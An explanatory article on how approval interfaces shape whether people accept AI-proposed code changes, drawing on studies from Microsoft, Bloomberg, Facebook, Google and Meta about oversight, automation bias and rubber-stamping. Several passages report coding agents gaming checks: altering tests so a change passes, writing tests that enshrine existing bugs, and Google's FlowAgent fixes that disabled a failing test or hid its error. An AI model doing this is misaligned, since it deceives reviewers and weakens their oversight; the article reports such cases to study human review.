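# How approval interfaces affect whether people accept or reject code changes proposed by AI

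## How a person accepts or rejects a change proposed by AI

An approval interface is the part of a screen where a person accepts or rejects an action that a computer system proposes. In software development, the proposal is now often a code change from a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and prepares code changes with little step-by-step direction. The person may have to accept or reject a finished bug fix, or a command that the agent needs to run partway through one. Where the request appears, how often requests come and what information comes with them can all affect the person's decision.

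### One bug fix, from report to merge

In a March 2026 account of ten months' work with GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Stephen Toub of Microsoft described a small repair that followed the usual route. GitHub is a website where teams store and review code. The repair was to dotnet/runtime, the repository (a shared store of code and its history) that holds the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running software.

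The bug was in the code that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A program that uses the decoder supplies a buffer, an area of memory to hold the result. If the text contained whitespace and the buffer was small, the decoder could report that the buffer was too short when it was large enough. A member of the .NET team opened an issue, or bug report, on GitHub with a way to reproduce the bug and a brief comment on its cause. A few minutes later, Toub assigned the issue to the agent.

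The agent then worked alone. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore and edit the code and run tests and linters (programs that flag suspect or untidy code) in a temporary environment. It keeps its edits on a branch, a separate line of the code's history, so nothing reaches the main codebase yet. In the Base64 case, it found where the decoder lacked a condition, added the `if` block, and wrote a few tests.

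A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase that people can discuss and review before anyone merges it. Reviewers mainly read the diff, which shows the lines of code the change adds, removes or alters. This saves them from rereading the whole program, but the diff doesn't show code that the change should have touched and didn't.

The results of the automatic checks appear next to the diff. These checks, which programmers often call continuous integration (CI), are builds, tests and code analysers that run each time someone uploads new edits. According to GitHub's *About status checks*, a reviewer sees each check as pending, passing or failing. A team can make particular checks compulsory. A green mark doesn't always mean that a check ran, since GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success" even when the check is compulsory.

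Copilot's pull requests require an extra approval. Checks that run on GitHub's own automation service can have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default they wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells that person to inspect the proposed changes before clicking. The person therefore makes this first decision without the results of those checks, which are available only later, when deciding whether to accept the changes.

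Then people review the code. GitHub lets a reviewer comment on individual lines and then submit the review as a comment, an approval or a request for changes. In dotnet/runtime, every pull request also gets automatic comments from an AI reviewer. The people who reviewed the Base64 fix asked for more tests, and the agent added them.

A reviewer can propose a small edit to a line of code as a suggested change, which appears as a comment inside the pull request. AI tools can use the same format. According to GitHub's *Incorporating feedback in your pull request*, someone with write access can accept a suggestion by pressing "Commit suggestion", typing a short message and pressing "Commit changes", or can collect several suggestions and apply them as a batch. People call this one-click acceptance. It takes more than one click, but nobody has to open an editor or retype the code.

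The last step is the merge, which brings the branch into the main codebase. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists at least one approving review and a pass on every required check as common conditions for merging, and the merge button stays disabled until the pull request meets them. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count approval from the person who gave Copilot the task, so someone else has to approve the change. GitHub does not count Copilot's own reviews either.

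The reviewers accepted the agent's Base64 fix, which was correct but handled only the case in the bug report. They could not see the missing cases in the diff. After the fix was merged, the developer who had reported the bug realised that it had other variants, so they reopened the issue and opened another pull request, while the agent's code stayed as it was.

### Approving an agent's actions while it works

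Pull-request review happens after the coding, but agents that run on a developer's own computer also ask for permission while they work. A permission prompt is a request to approve one action, such as a command or file edit, before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system) needs approval by default. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic calls this setting "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that it prevents a developer from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic now calls the setting Manual mode and offers others that let more actions through without a prompt.

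Reviewing a pull request and answering an agent's permission prompt are different jobs, though both are called approval. A pull request reviewer has a complete change, test results and, usually, as much time as the work needs. A developer at a permission prompt has only one command and whatever they remember of the task so far. The agent is waiting, so time spent thinking delays the developer's own work. The developer is normally the person who started the task, and no second reviewer checks their decision. A command that deletes files or sends data to an outside server may also be impossible to undo once it runs, whereas a team can reverse a bad merge with some effort.

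Approval prompts also appear far more often than pull requests, and people approve nearly all of them. Many of those approvals are surely right, because most steps in a coding task are harmless. But a single step can be hard to judge, because whether a file edit makes sense depends on later edits that the developer has not yet seen.

In plan approval, the agent writes a plan of several steps, and a person approves it before the work begins. GitHub's agent can research a repository and draft such a plan before it writes any code. Catching a misunderstanding of the task takes the least work at this stage, and the Base64 reviewers might have noticed then that the plan covered only one variant of the bug. But the code can depart from the plan, or follow it and contain an error that no plan would reveal, so somebody still has to read the diff.

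### Why the acceptance rate cannot measure oversight

The acceptance rate, the share of proposals that people accept, is the easiest number to collect about any of these interfaces, but it doesn't measure whether people decided correctly. A person makes a false acceptance by accepting a proposal that is wrong or harmful, and a false rejection by rejecting one that is correct and wanted.

A reviewer can be right to reject code that does what an issue requested, because the requested change may not be wanted. For another dotnet/runtime issue, the agent had to change regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text, so that certain odd patterns would count as invalid. It made the change cleanly, but had to alter several tests to get them to pass. When Toub read those alterations, he saw that the existing behaviour was deliberate, so he closed both the pull request and the issue.

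Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, 900 good and 100 defective, and two groups of people review the same changes through different interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes accepted | 855 | 810 |
| Good changes rejected (false rejections) | 45 | 90 |
| Defective changes accepted (false acceptances) | 45 | 90 |
| Defective changes rejected | 55 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

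The interfaces look identical on a dashboard, but people who use B accept twice as many defective changes. They accept 90% of the good changes and 90% of the defective ones, so their decisions are unrelated to quality. They would do as well by rejecting every tenth change without reading it. One in ten of the changes they accept is defective, the same proportion as among all the changes the agent produced.

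A little algebra shows how much room the number leaves. Let *d* be the share of proposals that are defective, *m* the share of defective proposals that people accept, and *r* the share of good proposals that they reject. Then

acceptance rate = (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) + *d* × *m*

When *d* is 0.1 and the acceptance rate is 0.9, the equation reduces to *m* = 9*r*, so different pairs of error rates can produce the same acceptance rate. A perfect reviewer, with *m* and *r* both at zero, accepts 90% of the changes. Given 1,000 changes, a reviewer who accepts all 100 defective ones and rejects 100 good ones also accepts 90%. The acceptance rate also depends on *d*, so it usually rises if the agent improves and the reviewers do not.

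Research on browser security ran into the same difficulty. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed users about websites, and measured how often users clicked through to the site anyway. A user who clicked through might have ignored the warning or judged it, perhaps rightly, to be a false alarm. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the ideal clickthrough rate for them was close to zero. Clickthrough rates for security certificate warnings were harder to interpret, because a harmless but badly configured site could trigger a warning. Code review resembles the certificate case, with good and bad proposals mixed in unknown proportions. To separate them, researchers have to know which changes were defective, either by planting defects beforehand or by following the accepted code afterwards. False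 rejections are particularly hard to find later, since discarded code never runs.

### Habituation, automation bias and rubber-stamping

Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that a person sees repeatedly. Akhawe and Felt found signs of it in Chrome's certificate warnings, where users clicked through the most common type faster than two rarer ones. The most common type, shown when the browser did not trust the certificate's issuer, made up 56% of the total. Users clicked through 49% of these warnings within 1.7 seconds. For the two rarer types, it took 2.2 and 2.7 seconds to reach 50%.

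This is a correlation, since the study didn't vary how often users saw each warning. Users responded most slowly to warnings about expired certificates, which tend to appear on sites that used to work, so surprise alone might have made them pause. Most users heeded five of the six kinds of warning, so the study doesn't support the view that people click through everything. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which users bypassed 70.2% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for Firefox's version.

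Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It can make a reviewer approve a faulty change because the automated checks passed, or skip a file because the AI reviewer left no comment there. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and the related problem of complacency, which is monitoring an automated system too little. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Complacency appeared when people were doing several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention.

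AI can propose code changes faster than people can review them. In Microsoft's account, Toub started nine pull requests from his phone during a single flight. He estimated that each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of his time had created five to nine hours of extra work for his colleagues. Overloaded reviewers may delay a decision instead of approving carelessly. A week later, three of the nine were still open, partly because reviewers had not reached them.

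Rubber-stamping means approving a change without examining it in a way that could have led to rejection. Habituation, automation bias and deadlines can all cause it. Speed alone does not prove it. Toub spent five minutes on a one-line fix in an unfamiliar part of the regular-expression code, where finding the fault by hand might have taken a day, and the fix was obvious once he saw it. People can still rubber-stamp a change when the interface requires a click. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed making operators of automated industrial plants keep a log so that they would pay attention, but observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

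Bainbridge also explained why a good system is hard to supervise. Drawing on earlier laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to code review, because a diff gives the reader something to do, but the point about long success transfers better. Someone who reviews 20 changes a week from an agent with a 10% defect rate sees about two defects a week, but at a 1% rate they see about one every five weeks. Each review still takes as much effort, and almost all end in the approval the reviewer would have given without reading.

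Bainbridge doubted the obvious remedies. More frequent failures would keep operators alert, but she warned against raising the failure rate artificially because operators would stop trusting the system. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. A skipped check that reports "Success" is a small modern example of this problem.

### What a designer can change

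A designer has some control over the placement, audience and frequency of approval requests. Placement is where the proposed change appears, such as in the pull request a programmer already has open or in a separate tool. Audience is who receives the request, which may be the person who set the task, the owner of the code, or a reviewer with no connection to either. Frequency includes both how many requests a person gets and how many actions each approval covers.

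Accepting a change can require anything from pressing one button to getting a second person's agreement. Requiring more effort does not reliably make people more careful. Akhawe and Felt found that people bypassed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one.

Labels identify the kind of thing a reviewer is looking at. An authorship label, for example, shows whether a change was written by a person, by an AI or with AI help. Evidence is the material that could justify accepting or rejecting the change, such as the diff, the test results and a record of what the agent did. It can fail to reveal a silent defect, which is an error in code that passes the automatic checks the reviewer can see. Microsoft found that its agent could write tests that treated an existing bug as the correct result. Such tests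 pass while the bug is present, and a later, correct fix makes them fail.

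## Bloomberg: fixes placed inside the pull request

Before AI systems wrote code fixes, engineers at Facebook had found that where a bug report appeared could determine whether anyone acted on it. Their tool, Infer, was a static analyser, which looks for errors in code without running it. Infer reported suspected bugs, such as the use of a value that might be missing, and left people to fix them.

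At first, Infer ran once a night over the whole Android codebase and produced a list of issues (Distefano et al., 2019, *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*). The team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms, yet the developers acted on almost none of them.

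The team then began running Infer during code review. When an engineer submitted a change, Infer analysed it and posted its findings as comments in the review tool. The fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers resolved, rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false alarm rate stayed the same.

Facebook's developers were not surprised, because a report about unrelated code forces a developer to switch from one problem to another, whereas someone who opens the review tool is already thinking about the change in front of them. It is also hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, since whoever caused it may have left the company. When a change introduces a bug, the developer who wrote it is usually a good choice. The team aimed to deliver comments in 15 to 20 minutes, because after an hour the review might have moved on.

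A rise from near zero to 70% is too big to be luck, even with so few issues on the first list. But some of it may have come from showing developers different bugs, as well as from showing them in a different place. The nightly run covered the whole codebase, including old bugs, while during review Infer normally reported only issues that the new change had introduced. A developer can fix a new bug by editing a change that is already open, but an old one needs a separate change with its own review.

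### From separate pull requests to B-Assist

Bloomberg, the financial data company, had similarly disappointing results with a tool that wrote the changes itself. The tool removed old feature flags, which are switches in the code that turn a feature on or off, and submitted its changes as new pull requests. Engineers accepted 5–8% of them in their daily work. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues, 2023) calls these "blind pull requests" because nobody has considered whether the change matters to the reviewer's work or whether the reviewer knows the code. In a November 2023 announcement, the same team wrote that such changes were often irrelevant to a project's current goals or came without enough explanation.

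The idea for a different approach came from Bloomberg's earlier research. For *Towards Developer-Centered Automatic Program Repair* (2022), Winter, Nowack and colleagues held six focus groups with 17 people who had built or used Fixie, a Bloomberg tool that learns repair patterns from engineers' past fixes. One participant suggested putting fixes in pull requests developers already had open, because they had just worked on that code and would probably engage with a fix for it.

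Williams and colleagues turned this into three criteria. A patch should arrive at the right time, when an engineer expects feedback and isn't busy with something else. It should go to the right person, someone who knows that part of the codebase. And it should come in the right context, meaning it concerns the code the engineer is changing. An open pull request largely meets all three, since its author has just written the code and the team has already assigned reviewers.

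Their tool, B-Assist, was a joint project of Bloomberg and University College London. It works as follows:

1. An engineer opens a pull request, or adds a commit (a saved set of edits) to an existing one. This starts the automatic checks.
2. As part of those checks, an umbrella program runs several analysis and repair tools. They include Fixie and clang-tidy, a common checker for C++ code that can also rewrite some of the code it flags. The umbrella program collects their patches in a report.
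3. When the checks finish, B-Assist reads the report. It keeps patches for lines that the pull request modified, or for lines very close to them, and drops the rest.
4. A converter turns each remaining patch into the format of a GitHub suggested change.
5. B-Assist posts the suggestions in the pull request, where an engineer can accept or reject each one.

B-Assist itself, then, writes no fixes. It decides which of the other tools' fixes people see, and where.

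A suggested change can replace only one run of adjacent lines, so B-Assist can't fit a repair that alters lines 40 and 90 into a single suggestion. Some repair tools split such a repair into separate patches, and B-Assist may then present only one of them. An engineer who accepts it gets part of a repair, possibly with no sign that the rest exists. When a bug needs an edit in a file that the pull request doesn't touch, the filter in step 3 can also lead to an incomplete fix, like the Base64 one in dotnet/runtime. Williams and colleagues accept this as a trade-off between effectiveness and relevance.

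Human reviewers mostly use suggested changes for small improvements too. For *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025) collected 8,672 suggestions from 46 open-source projects and classified 1,775 of them. Nearly half improved working code, about a quarter concerned documentation, and only 8% were fixes. Teams merged 76.2% of the pull requests with suggestions and 65.7% of those without, but the ones with suggestions took longer to resolve. The higher merge rate is weak evidence for the format, because reviewers may write more suggestions on pull requests they already want to merge.

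### What Bloomberg's engineers said

Before building B-Assist, Williams and colleagues described the idea to 34 Bloomberg employees, nearly all engineers, and 97% thought it would be useful. When asked where they would like to apply automatic fixes, 36% chose an existing pull request, 17% their code editor and 12% a new pull request, while 31% had no preference. The paper describes this as a majority for existing pull requests over new ones, although well under half of respondents chose existing pull requests.

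Most of the engineers didn't want many suggestions, even inside the pull request. For a pull request with about 100 changed lines, 32% were willing to review up to five suggestions and another 32% up to ten. Some of the others would review any number if all of them were relevant.

The team demonstrated a prototype to 25 people, who then answered a short survey. They most wanted fixes for missing or unused imports (the lines that bring in code from elsewhere), followed by null dereferences (attempts to use a missing value) and formatting. Several didn't want to approve formatting fixes one at a time, and one wrote that this "sounds rather painful".

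Most feature requests were about evidence. Participants wanted each suggestion to give the reason for the change and name the tool that produced it. The reason would help them tell an error from a matter of taste, and the tool's name would let them run the same check on their own machines. The team added both, but the underlying tools could supply only limited explanations.

The 74.56% acceptance rate comes from the third study, a set of interviews with 11 engineers. The researchers generated ten suggestions in a mock repository and asked each engineer what they would do if the suggestion appeared on their own pull request. They could accept it, edit it and then accept it, fix the problem their own way, or ignore or reject it. Williams and colleagues counted the first two answers as acceptance. They published percentages, which convert into these numbers of people:

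| Suggested fix | Accept | Edit, then accept | Fix it their own way | Ignore or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Newer language standard | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Function definition | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3. Performance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Dead code | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 5. Best practice | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Readability | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7. Formatting | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Formatting | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
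| 9. Dependencies | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Dependencies | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All ten** | **72** | **10** | **22** | **6** |

That makes 82 acceptances out of 110 answers, or 74.5% (the published 74.56% is an average of rounded percentages). The engineers dismissed a suggestion outright six times (5.46% in the paper).

Everyone accepted the four routine fixes, numbers 7 to 10. For the other six, the published acceptance rates are 90.9%, 36.4%, 54.6%, 27.3%, 63.7% and 72.7%, and their average is

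(90.9 + 36.4 + 54.6 + 27.3 + 63.7 + 72.7) ÷ 6 = 57.6%

Williams's slides for an April 2024 conference talk give the same 57.6% for these six harder suggestions, under the heading of correctness and best practices. That rate falls to 42% (28 of 66) if only fixes accepted without edits count. The headline rate depends heavily on the mix of examples. With eight routine fixes and two harder ones, it would have exceeded 90% with no change to the interface.

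Engineers could find a patch useful even if they declined it, so a tool with a low acceptance rate may still help people. Eight of the 11 engineers wanted to remove the dead code their own way, but all 11 rated the suggestion at least four out of five for usefulness because it had identified a real problem.

Engineers declined suggestions mainly because the suggestions were unclear, and relevance to their work was a smaller problem. Better placement does not solve either problem. One engineer pointed out that the performance fix was in a test file, where speed mattered less, and couldn't see what it would achieve.

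The same engineer said that one of the dependency fixes would be much more useful if it were based on an actual search of the dependencies. The fix may well have been right, but this engineer, like the other 10, accepted it without knowing whether anything had done that search.

Some interviewees worried about how easy B-Assist made it to change the codebase, and the researchers took this as a warning about over-reliance. One said that a reviewer needs to know the code well, and that whether to show a fix at all should depend on the issue and the tool's confidence. This engineer also liked not having to go back to the code editor. Skipping the editor causes both the convenience and the worry, because going back takes time but also shows the engineer the surrounding code.

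### Comparing 74.56% with 5–8%

Comparing 74.56% with the 5–8% for the feature-flag tool doesn't show that moving fixes into open pull requests produced a roughly tenfold gain.

The 5–8% comes from real use, where engineers had deadlines and could ignore a pull request for as long as they liked. The 74.56% comes from what people said they would do in one-to-one interviews, where the interviewer asked about every suggestion in turn. They risked nothing by saying yes, since no accepted fix went into a product. Of the ten examples, the researchers took three from their own repositories, made four by putting errors into working code, and wrote three from scratch using the tools' documentation.

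The changes also differed in how hard they were to judge. Removing a feature flag can mean deleting a whole path through the program, and the reviewer has to know that nobody needs it any more. Adding a missing import is much easier to judge. A fair test would take the same set of fixes and randomly show each one in either an open pull request or a new one, but Bloomberg didn't run such a test.

Earlier repair tools are a slightly better comparison, because Williams and colleagues describe their results as coming from controlled studies with willing reviewers. The conference slides list acceptance rates of 42% for Facebook's Getafix and 48% for Bloomberg's own Fixie. The 57.6% rate for B-Assist's harder fixes is higher, but with 11 interviewees and different patches, the gap could easily be noise.

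The 74.56% has since been cited as a result from actual use. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) describes B-Assist as a tool "deployed at Bloomberg" that reached this rate, and lists it alongside results from real pull requests, including a rate of 21.1% for its own. B-Assist was in use, and covered 1,000 repositories by November 2023, according to the team's announcement. But the slides from April 2024 still list collecting usage data as future work, and Bloomberg doesn't appear to have published an acceptance rate from daily use since then.

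Even a rate from daily use would need careful interpretation. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) separates three events that people tend to confuse: applying a suggested edit, closing the comment thread, and repairing the problem. At Google, authors addressed 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying a machine-learning system's suggested edit. At Beko, an appliance maker, people resolved 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. These rates can't be compared because one counts applied edits and the other counts resolved comments, and neither measures how many bugs were repaired.

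### Later evidence from tools in use

In a small field study by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered advice on code quality without being asked (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*). It made 229 offers over five days of ordinary work, and developers' responses varied with timing. They opened 52% of the offers that came just after a commit. When an offer came just after they had declined an AI edit, they opened it 31% of the time and dismissed it 62% of the time.

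This fits the Facebook engineers' account, in which people welcome comments on work they have just finished. But the offers differed in content as well as timing. The assistant offered to review the developer's own changes after a commit, but after the developer declined an AI edit, it offered more help from the same AI, which one participant compared to advertising. The data came from only 18 machines, falling to eight by the fifth day, so a few keen users could have moved the percentages.

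The developers also accepted or copied suggestions faster when the assistant made them unprompted, taking 45 seconds on average, compared with 101 seconds when the developers had started the conversation. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed advice is easier to understand. It could equally mean that people examined the advice less, and the researchers collected no source code that could settle the question. Only 27% of the participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

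Google has published much larger numbers. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a coding agent that repairs failing tests before a change enters the codebase. Like B-Assist, it attaches its fix to a change that a developer already has open. Google runs hundreds of analyses on each change, so the team put the fix inside the notice about the failed test to avoid adding another comment. FlowAgent also includes a short AI-written summary of the cause, the kind of explanation Bloomberg's engineers had asked for.

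FlowAgent meets all three of Bloomberg's criteria about as well as a tool can, but developers still applied few of its fixes. After its launch in October 2025, it posted fixes on 295,508 changes. Developers opened a preview on 65,069 of these (22%) and applied a fix on 28,554, or 44% of the changes they previewed. This is only 9.7% of all the changes with a posted fix, not far above the feature-flag tool's 5–8%. On most changes, developers didn't open a preview at all. The B-Assist interviews couldn't measure this drop-off because interviewees had to look at every suggestion.

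The 9.7% understates FlowAgent's usefulness. Some developers read the fix but typed their own version, because they wanted a slightly different edit or feared a conflict with work in their editor. Others got the fix too late. FlowAgent took about ten minutes to produce a typical successful fix, while a quarter of Google's developers make their next edit within seven minutes of a test failure, and half within about 27. FlowAgent discarded 126,310 finished fixes, 30% of the total, because the developer had already edited or submitted the change. One developer who had spent the day tracking down a fault by hand confirmed that the agent's answer was correct and would have saved a lot of time.

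Many of the refusals were good decisions. Among the fixes that developers previewed and declined, Ziftci and colleagues found one that disabled the failing test and one that caught the test's error and hid it. Others undid the change the developer was trying to make. All of these could make a failing check pass. Before the launch, three experienced developers reviewed the agent's fixes for 195 test failures and judged 131 (67%) correct. If the posted fixes were about as good, an acceptance rate of 74.56% would have meant that developers were applying some wrong fixes. The agent ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer model would probably fix more failures correctly.

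Google's developers could apply the same fixes in a web-based review tool or in their code editor. They applied 38% of the fixes they previewed in the review tool and 60% of those they previewed in the editor. But some developers previewed a fix in the review tool first and moved to the editor once they had decided to use it. The higher rate is therefore not clear evidence for the editor, which only 17% of Bloomberg's survey respondents had preferred.

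Fixes that span many files have stayed in separate pull requests. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) lets a person assign a security alert to Copilot, which writes a fix, reruns the original analysis to confirm that the alert is gone, and opens a pull request. The fix isn't limited to one run of lines, and the pull request isn't blind in Bloomberg's sense because someone asked for it.

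Bloomberg also uses separate pull requests for maintenance. In a 2025 talk, *What We Learned Deploying AI within Bloomberg's Engineering Organization*, Lei Zhang, the company's head of technology infrastructure, described "uplift agents" that scan the codebase for software that needs patching. The agents are meant to give an engineer the maintenance ticket together with a pull request that contains the fix and the reasoning behind it. Much of this work is on code that nobody is currently editing, so B-Assist's filter would have dropped it. Zhang said that since Bloomberg had introduced AI tools, the number of open pull requests and the time to merge them had both increased, because people still had to review all the new code.

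## Meta: who is shown the AI patch

Bloomberg's B-Assist posted fixes where both an open pull request's author and its reviewers could see them. In late 2024, Meta ran two randomised trials that tested who should see an AI-written patch. In one, authors and reviewers both saw the patches. In the other, reviewers saw a patch only if they clicked to expand it.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, Metamate for Code Review (MetaMateCR). Its patches answer comments from human reviewers, whereas B-Assist's fixes came from analysis tools that had found a problem by themselves. With MetaMateCR, a person has already decided that something should change, but the patch may not make the change that person meant.

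### From a comment to a patch

Engineers at Meta call a change under review a diff, and they review it in a tool called Phabricator. MetaMateCR works as follows:

1. A reviewer selects some lines of a diff and writes a comment on them.
2. A language model decides whether the comment is actionable, meaning that it calls for an edit to the code. In a test on 240 comments, 81% of those it labelled actionable really were, and it found 92% of the actionable ones.
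3. Another model receives the file, the comment and the lines it refers to, and writes a patch.
4. Validators (linters, tests and builds) run on the patch.
5. If the patch passes all the checks, or if the reviewer approves it, the author sees a preview below the comment.
6. The author applies the patch, edits it or leaves it alone.

Authors can accept a patch in Phabricator without opening a code editor. They can also insert it from the editor, or use a dialog that gathers every suggestion on the diff and publishes a new version with the ones they choose. Some prefer to copy and paste. Meta counts a pasted patch as accepted only if exactly the same code appears on the expected lines, so its published acceptance rates are probably a little low.

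Reviewers can vote on a patch too. A reviewer's approval makes the patch more prominent for the author, and a disapproval collapses it for everyone. Because of the "or" in step 5, the author can also be shown a patch that failed a check if a reviewer approves it.

### Google gave reviewers more to look at

Google had already built a similar system and had moved in the opposite direction. Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues explain in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (2024) that in the first version, only the code's author could preview the suggested edit. Reviewers complained that they were uncomfortable with a model interpreting their comments for someone else, particularly since new engineers at Google learn local conventions from code review.

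In the second version, a suggested edit appears while the reviewer is still typing the comment, and the reviewer can reject it before the author sees it. At first the system waited 1.5 seconds after the reviewer began to type, and many suggestions arrived after the reviewer had moved on. Google cut the wait to half a second and sped up the model. Reviewers then previewed 12% more edits, and authors' acceptance rose by 18%.

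Reviewers initially approved only about half of the AI edits that responded to their comments, which suggests that they can often tell when a patch has missed the point. Authors applied about 14% of the edits that reached them in the first version and 23% in the second. Some of that rise must have come from the second version also displaying edits to authors without a click.

The reviewer's check also had limits. Google lowered the model's minimum precision, the share of its suggestions that had to be correct in testing, from 50% to 40%, reasoning that reviewers could discard the obvious mistakes. But if a reviewer did nothing, the author still received the edit labeled "Reviewed", so the author could not tell from the label whether the reviewer had studied the edit or never noticed it.

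Google did not publish what all this cost reviewers in time, as Maddila and colleagues point out. Meta's trials measured that cost.

### Two trials of review time

The first trial ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024. Meta compared reviews that had no AI patches with reviews in which both the author and the reviewer saw patches written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It measured three durations. Time in review is how long a diff spends waiting for or undergoing review, excluding the author's rework. Viewing time is how long reviewers spend looking at the diff in Phabricator. Total time runs from the diff's publication until someone accepts or abandons it.

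When the patches were visible, diffs spent 5.5% longer in review and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at the diffs. (The paper's text gives 5.5% for both, but its table gives 6.7% for viewing time.) The median review at Meta takes about two and a half hours, so a 5.5% increase adds roughly eight minutes.

Meta withdrew the feature and investigated. Reviews took longer when the screen displayed more patches, even if people looked at them without voting. This is weak evidence on its own, since a diff with many patches also has many comments and would take longer to review anyway. Engineers gave the team more useful evidence. They said they felt they had to vet every AI patch before they could accept the diff, so they were reviewing the model's code as well as the author's.

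For the second trial, from 22 November to 18 December, the team collapsed each patch on the reviewer's screen. Reviewers could still expand it, and authors saw it as before. The control group again had no AI patches.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% (p = .029) | +0.42% (p = .86) |
| Viewing time | +6.7% (p < .001) | +1.24% (p = .66) |
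| Total time | +3.0% (p = .095) | +0.26% (p = .67) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the patches had no effect. The collapsed patches caused no statistically significant slowdown at the usual threshold of .05.

That is weaker than showing that they caused none. A non-significant result can come from a small effect or from a noisy measurement, and a reader can estimate the noise from the p-value. For time in review, a p-value of .86 means that the estimate lies about 0.176 standard errors from zero:

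standard error ≈ 0.42 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 2.4 percentage points

95% interval ≈ 0.42 ± (1.96 × 2.4), or about −4% to +5%

The trial can't rule out a 5% slowdown, nearly as large as the one Meta had found when reviewers could see the patches. The interval for viewing time is about −4% to +7%. The interval for total time is much narrower, at about −1% to +1.5%, and is the best evidence that the new design didn't delay engineers.

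The trials also don't establish that collapsing the patches removed the slowdown, even though one found a significant effect and the other didn't. The statistician Andrew Gelman warned in *the difference* (2005) that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. Here the two estimates for time in review differ by 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, which gives a p-value of roughly .14. The difference in viewing time isn't significant either.

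The redesign probably helped, because reviewers had explained why they were slow and Meta removed the cause they named. But Meta never compared visible and collapsed patches over the same weeks, with reviewers or diffs randomly assigned to each.

### What authors applied

Meta measured acceptance with two formulas:

ActionableToApplied = patches applied ÷ actionable comments

ShownToApplied = patches applied ÷ patches shown

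Dividing ActionableToApplied by ShownToApplied gives the share of actionable comments that led to a patch on the author's screen. In the trial with visible patches, for example, this was 10.71 ÷ 19.90, or 53.8%. For every 1,000 actionable comments, the published rates work out like this:

| | Patches shown | Patches applied | ActionableToApplied | ShownToApplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, visible to reviewers | 538 | 107 | 10.71% | 19.90% |
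| GPT-4o, collapsed for reviewers | 495 | 105 | 10.53% | 21.27% |
| SmallLSFT rollout | 585 | 161 | 16.13% | 27.55% |
| LargeLSFT rollout | 687 | 198 | 19.75% | 28.74% |

Hiding the patches from reviewers had little effect on how often authors applied them. Authors applied 107 patches per 1,000 comments in one trial and 105 in the other, and neither acceptance rate changed significantly.

Acceptance rose much more after Meta replaced the model. The new models, SmallLSFT and LargeLSFT, were versions of Meta's Llama model that it had trained further on its internal code and on past review comments paired with the edits that resolved them. Meta trained SmallLSFT on 2,900 of these pairs and released it to all its engineers from 18 December 2024 to 14 January 2025. It trained LargeLSFT on 64,000 pairs and released it to all its engineers from 1 February to 2 March 2025.

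About half of the rise from 105 to 198 applied patches per 1,000 comments came from code authors seeing more patches, and the rest came from their applying a larger share of what they saw. Between SmallLSFT and LargeLSFT, about three-quarters of the gain came from showing more patches. Maddila and colleagues suspect that about the same number of patches were shown for both models, but their rates work out to 585 per 1,000 comments for SmallLSFT and 687 for LargeLSFT.

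The rollouts had no control group because everyone got each new model at once. Engineers were also getting used to the tool, and SmallLSFT's four weeks included the Christmas holidays. But a separate offline test supports the view that the new models were better. Given 206 old comments, GPT-4o reproduced the human engineer's edit exactly 122 times, SmallLSFT 130 and LargeLSFT 140.

Those gains are modest compared with the near doubling in use, and house style may explain part of the gap. In one example, a reviewer asked the author to check whether a dictionary contained a key and to set a value if it didn't. GPT-4o's patch worked, but it used an outdated PHP function. Meta's engineers write in Hack, a language derived from PHP, and both Llama versions used Hack's newer features. An author would have had a good reason to reject GPT-4o's patch even though it worked.

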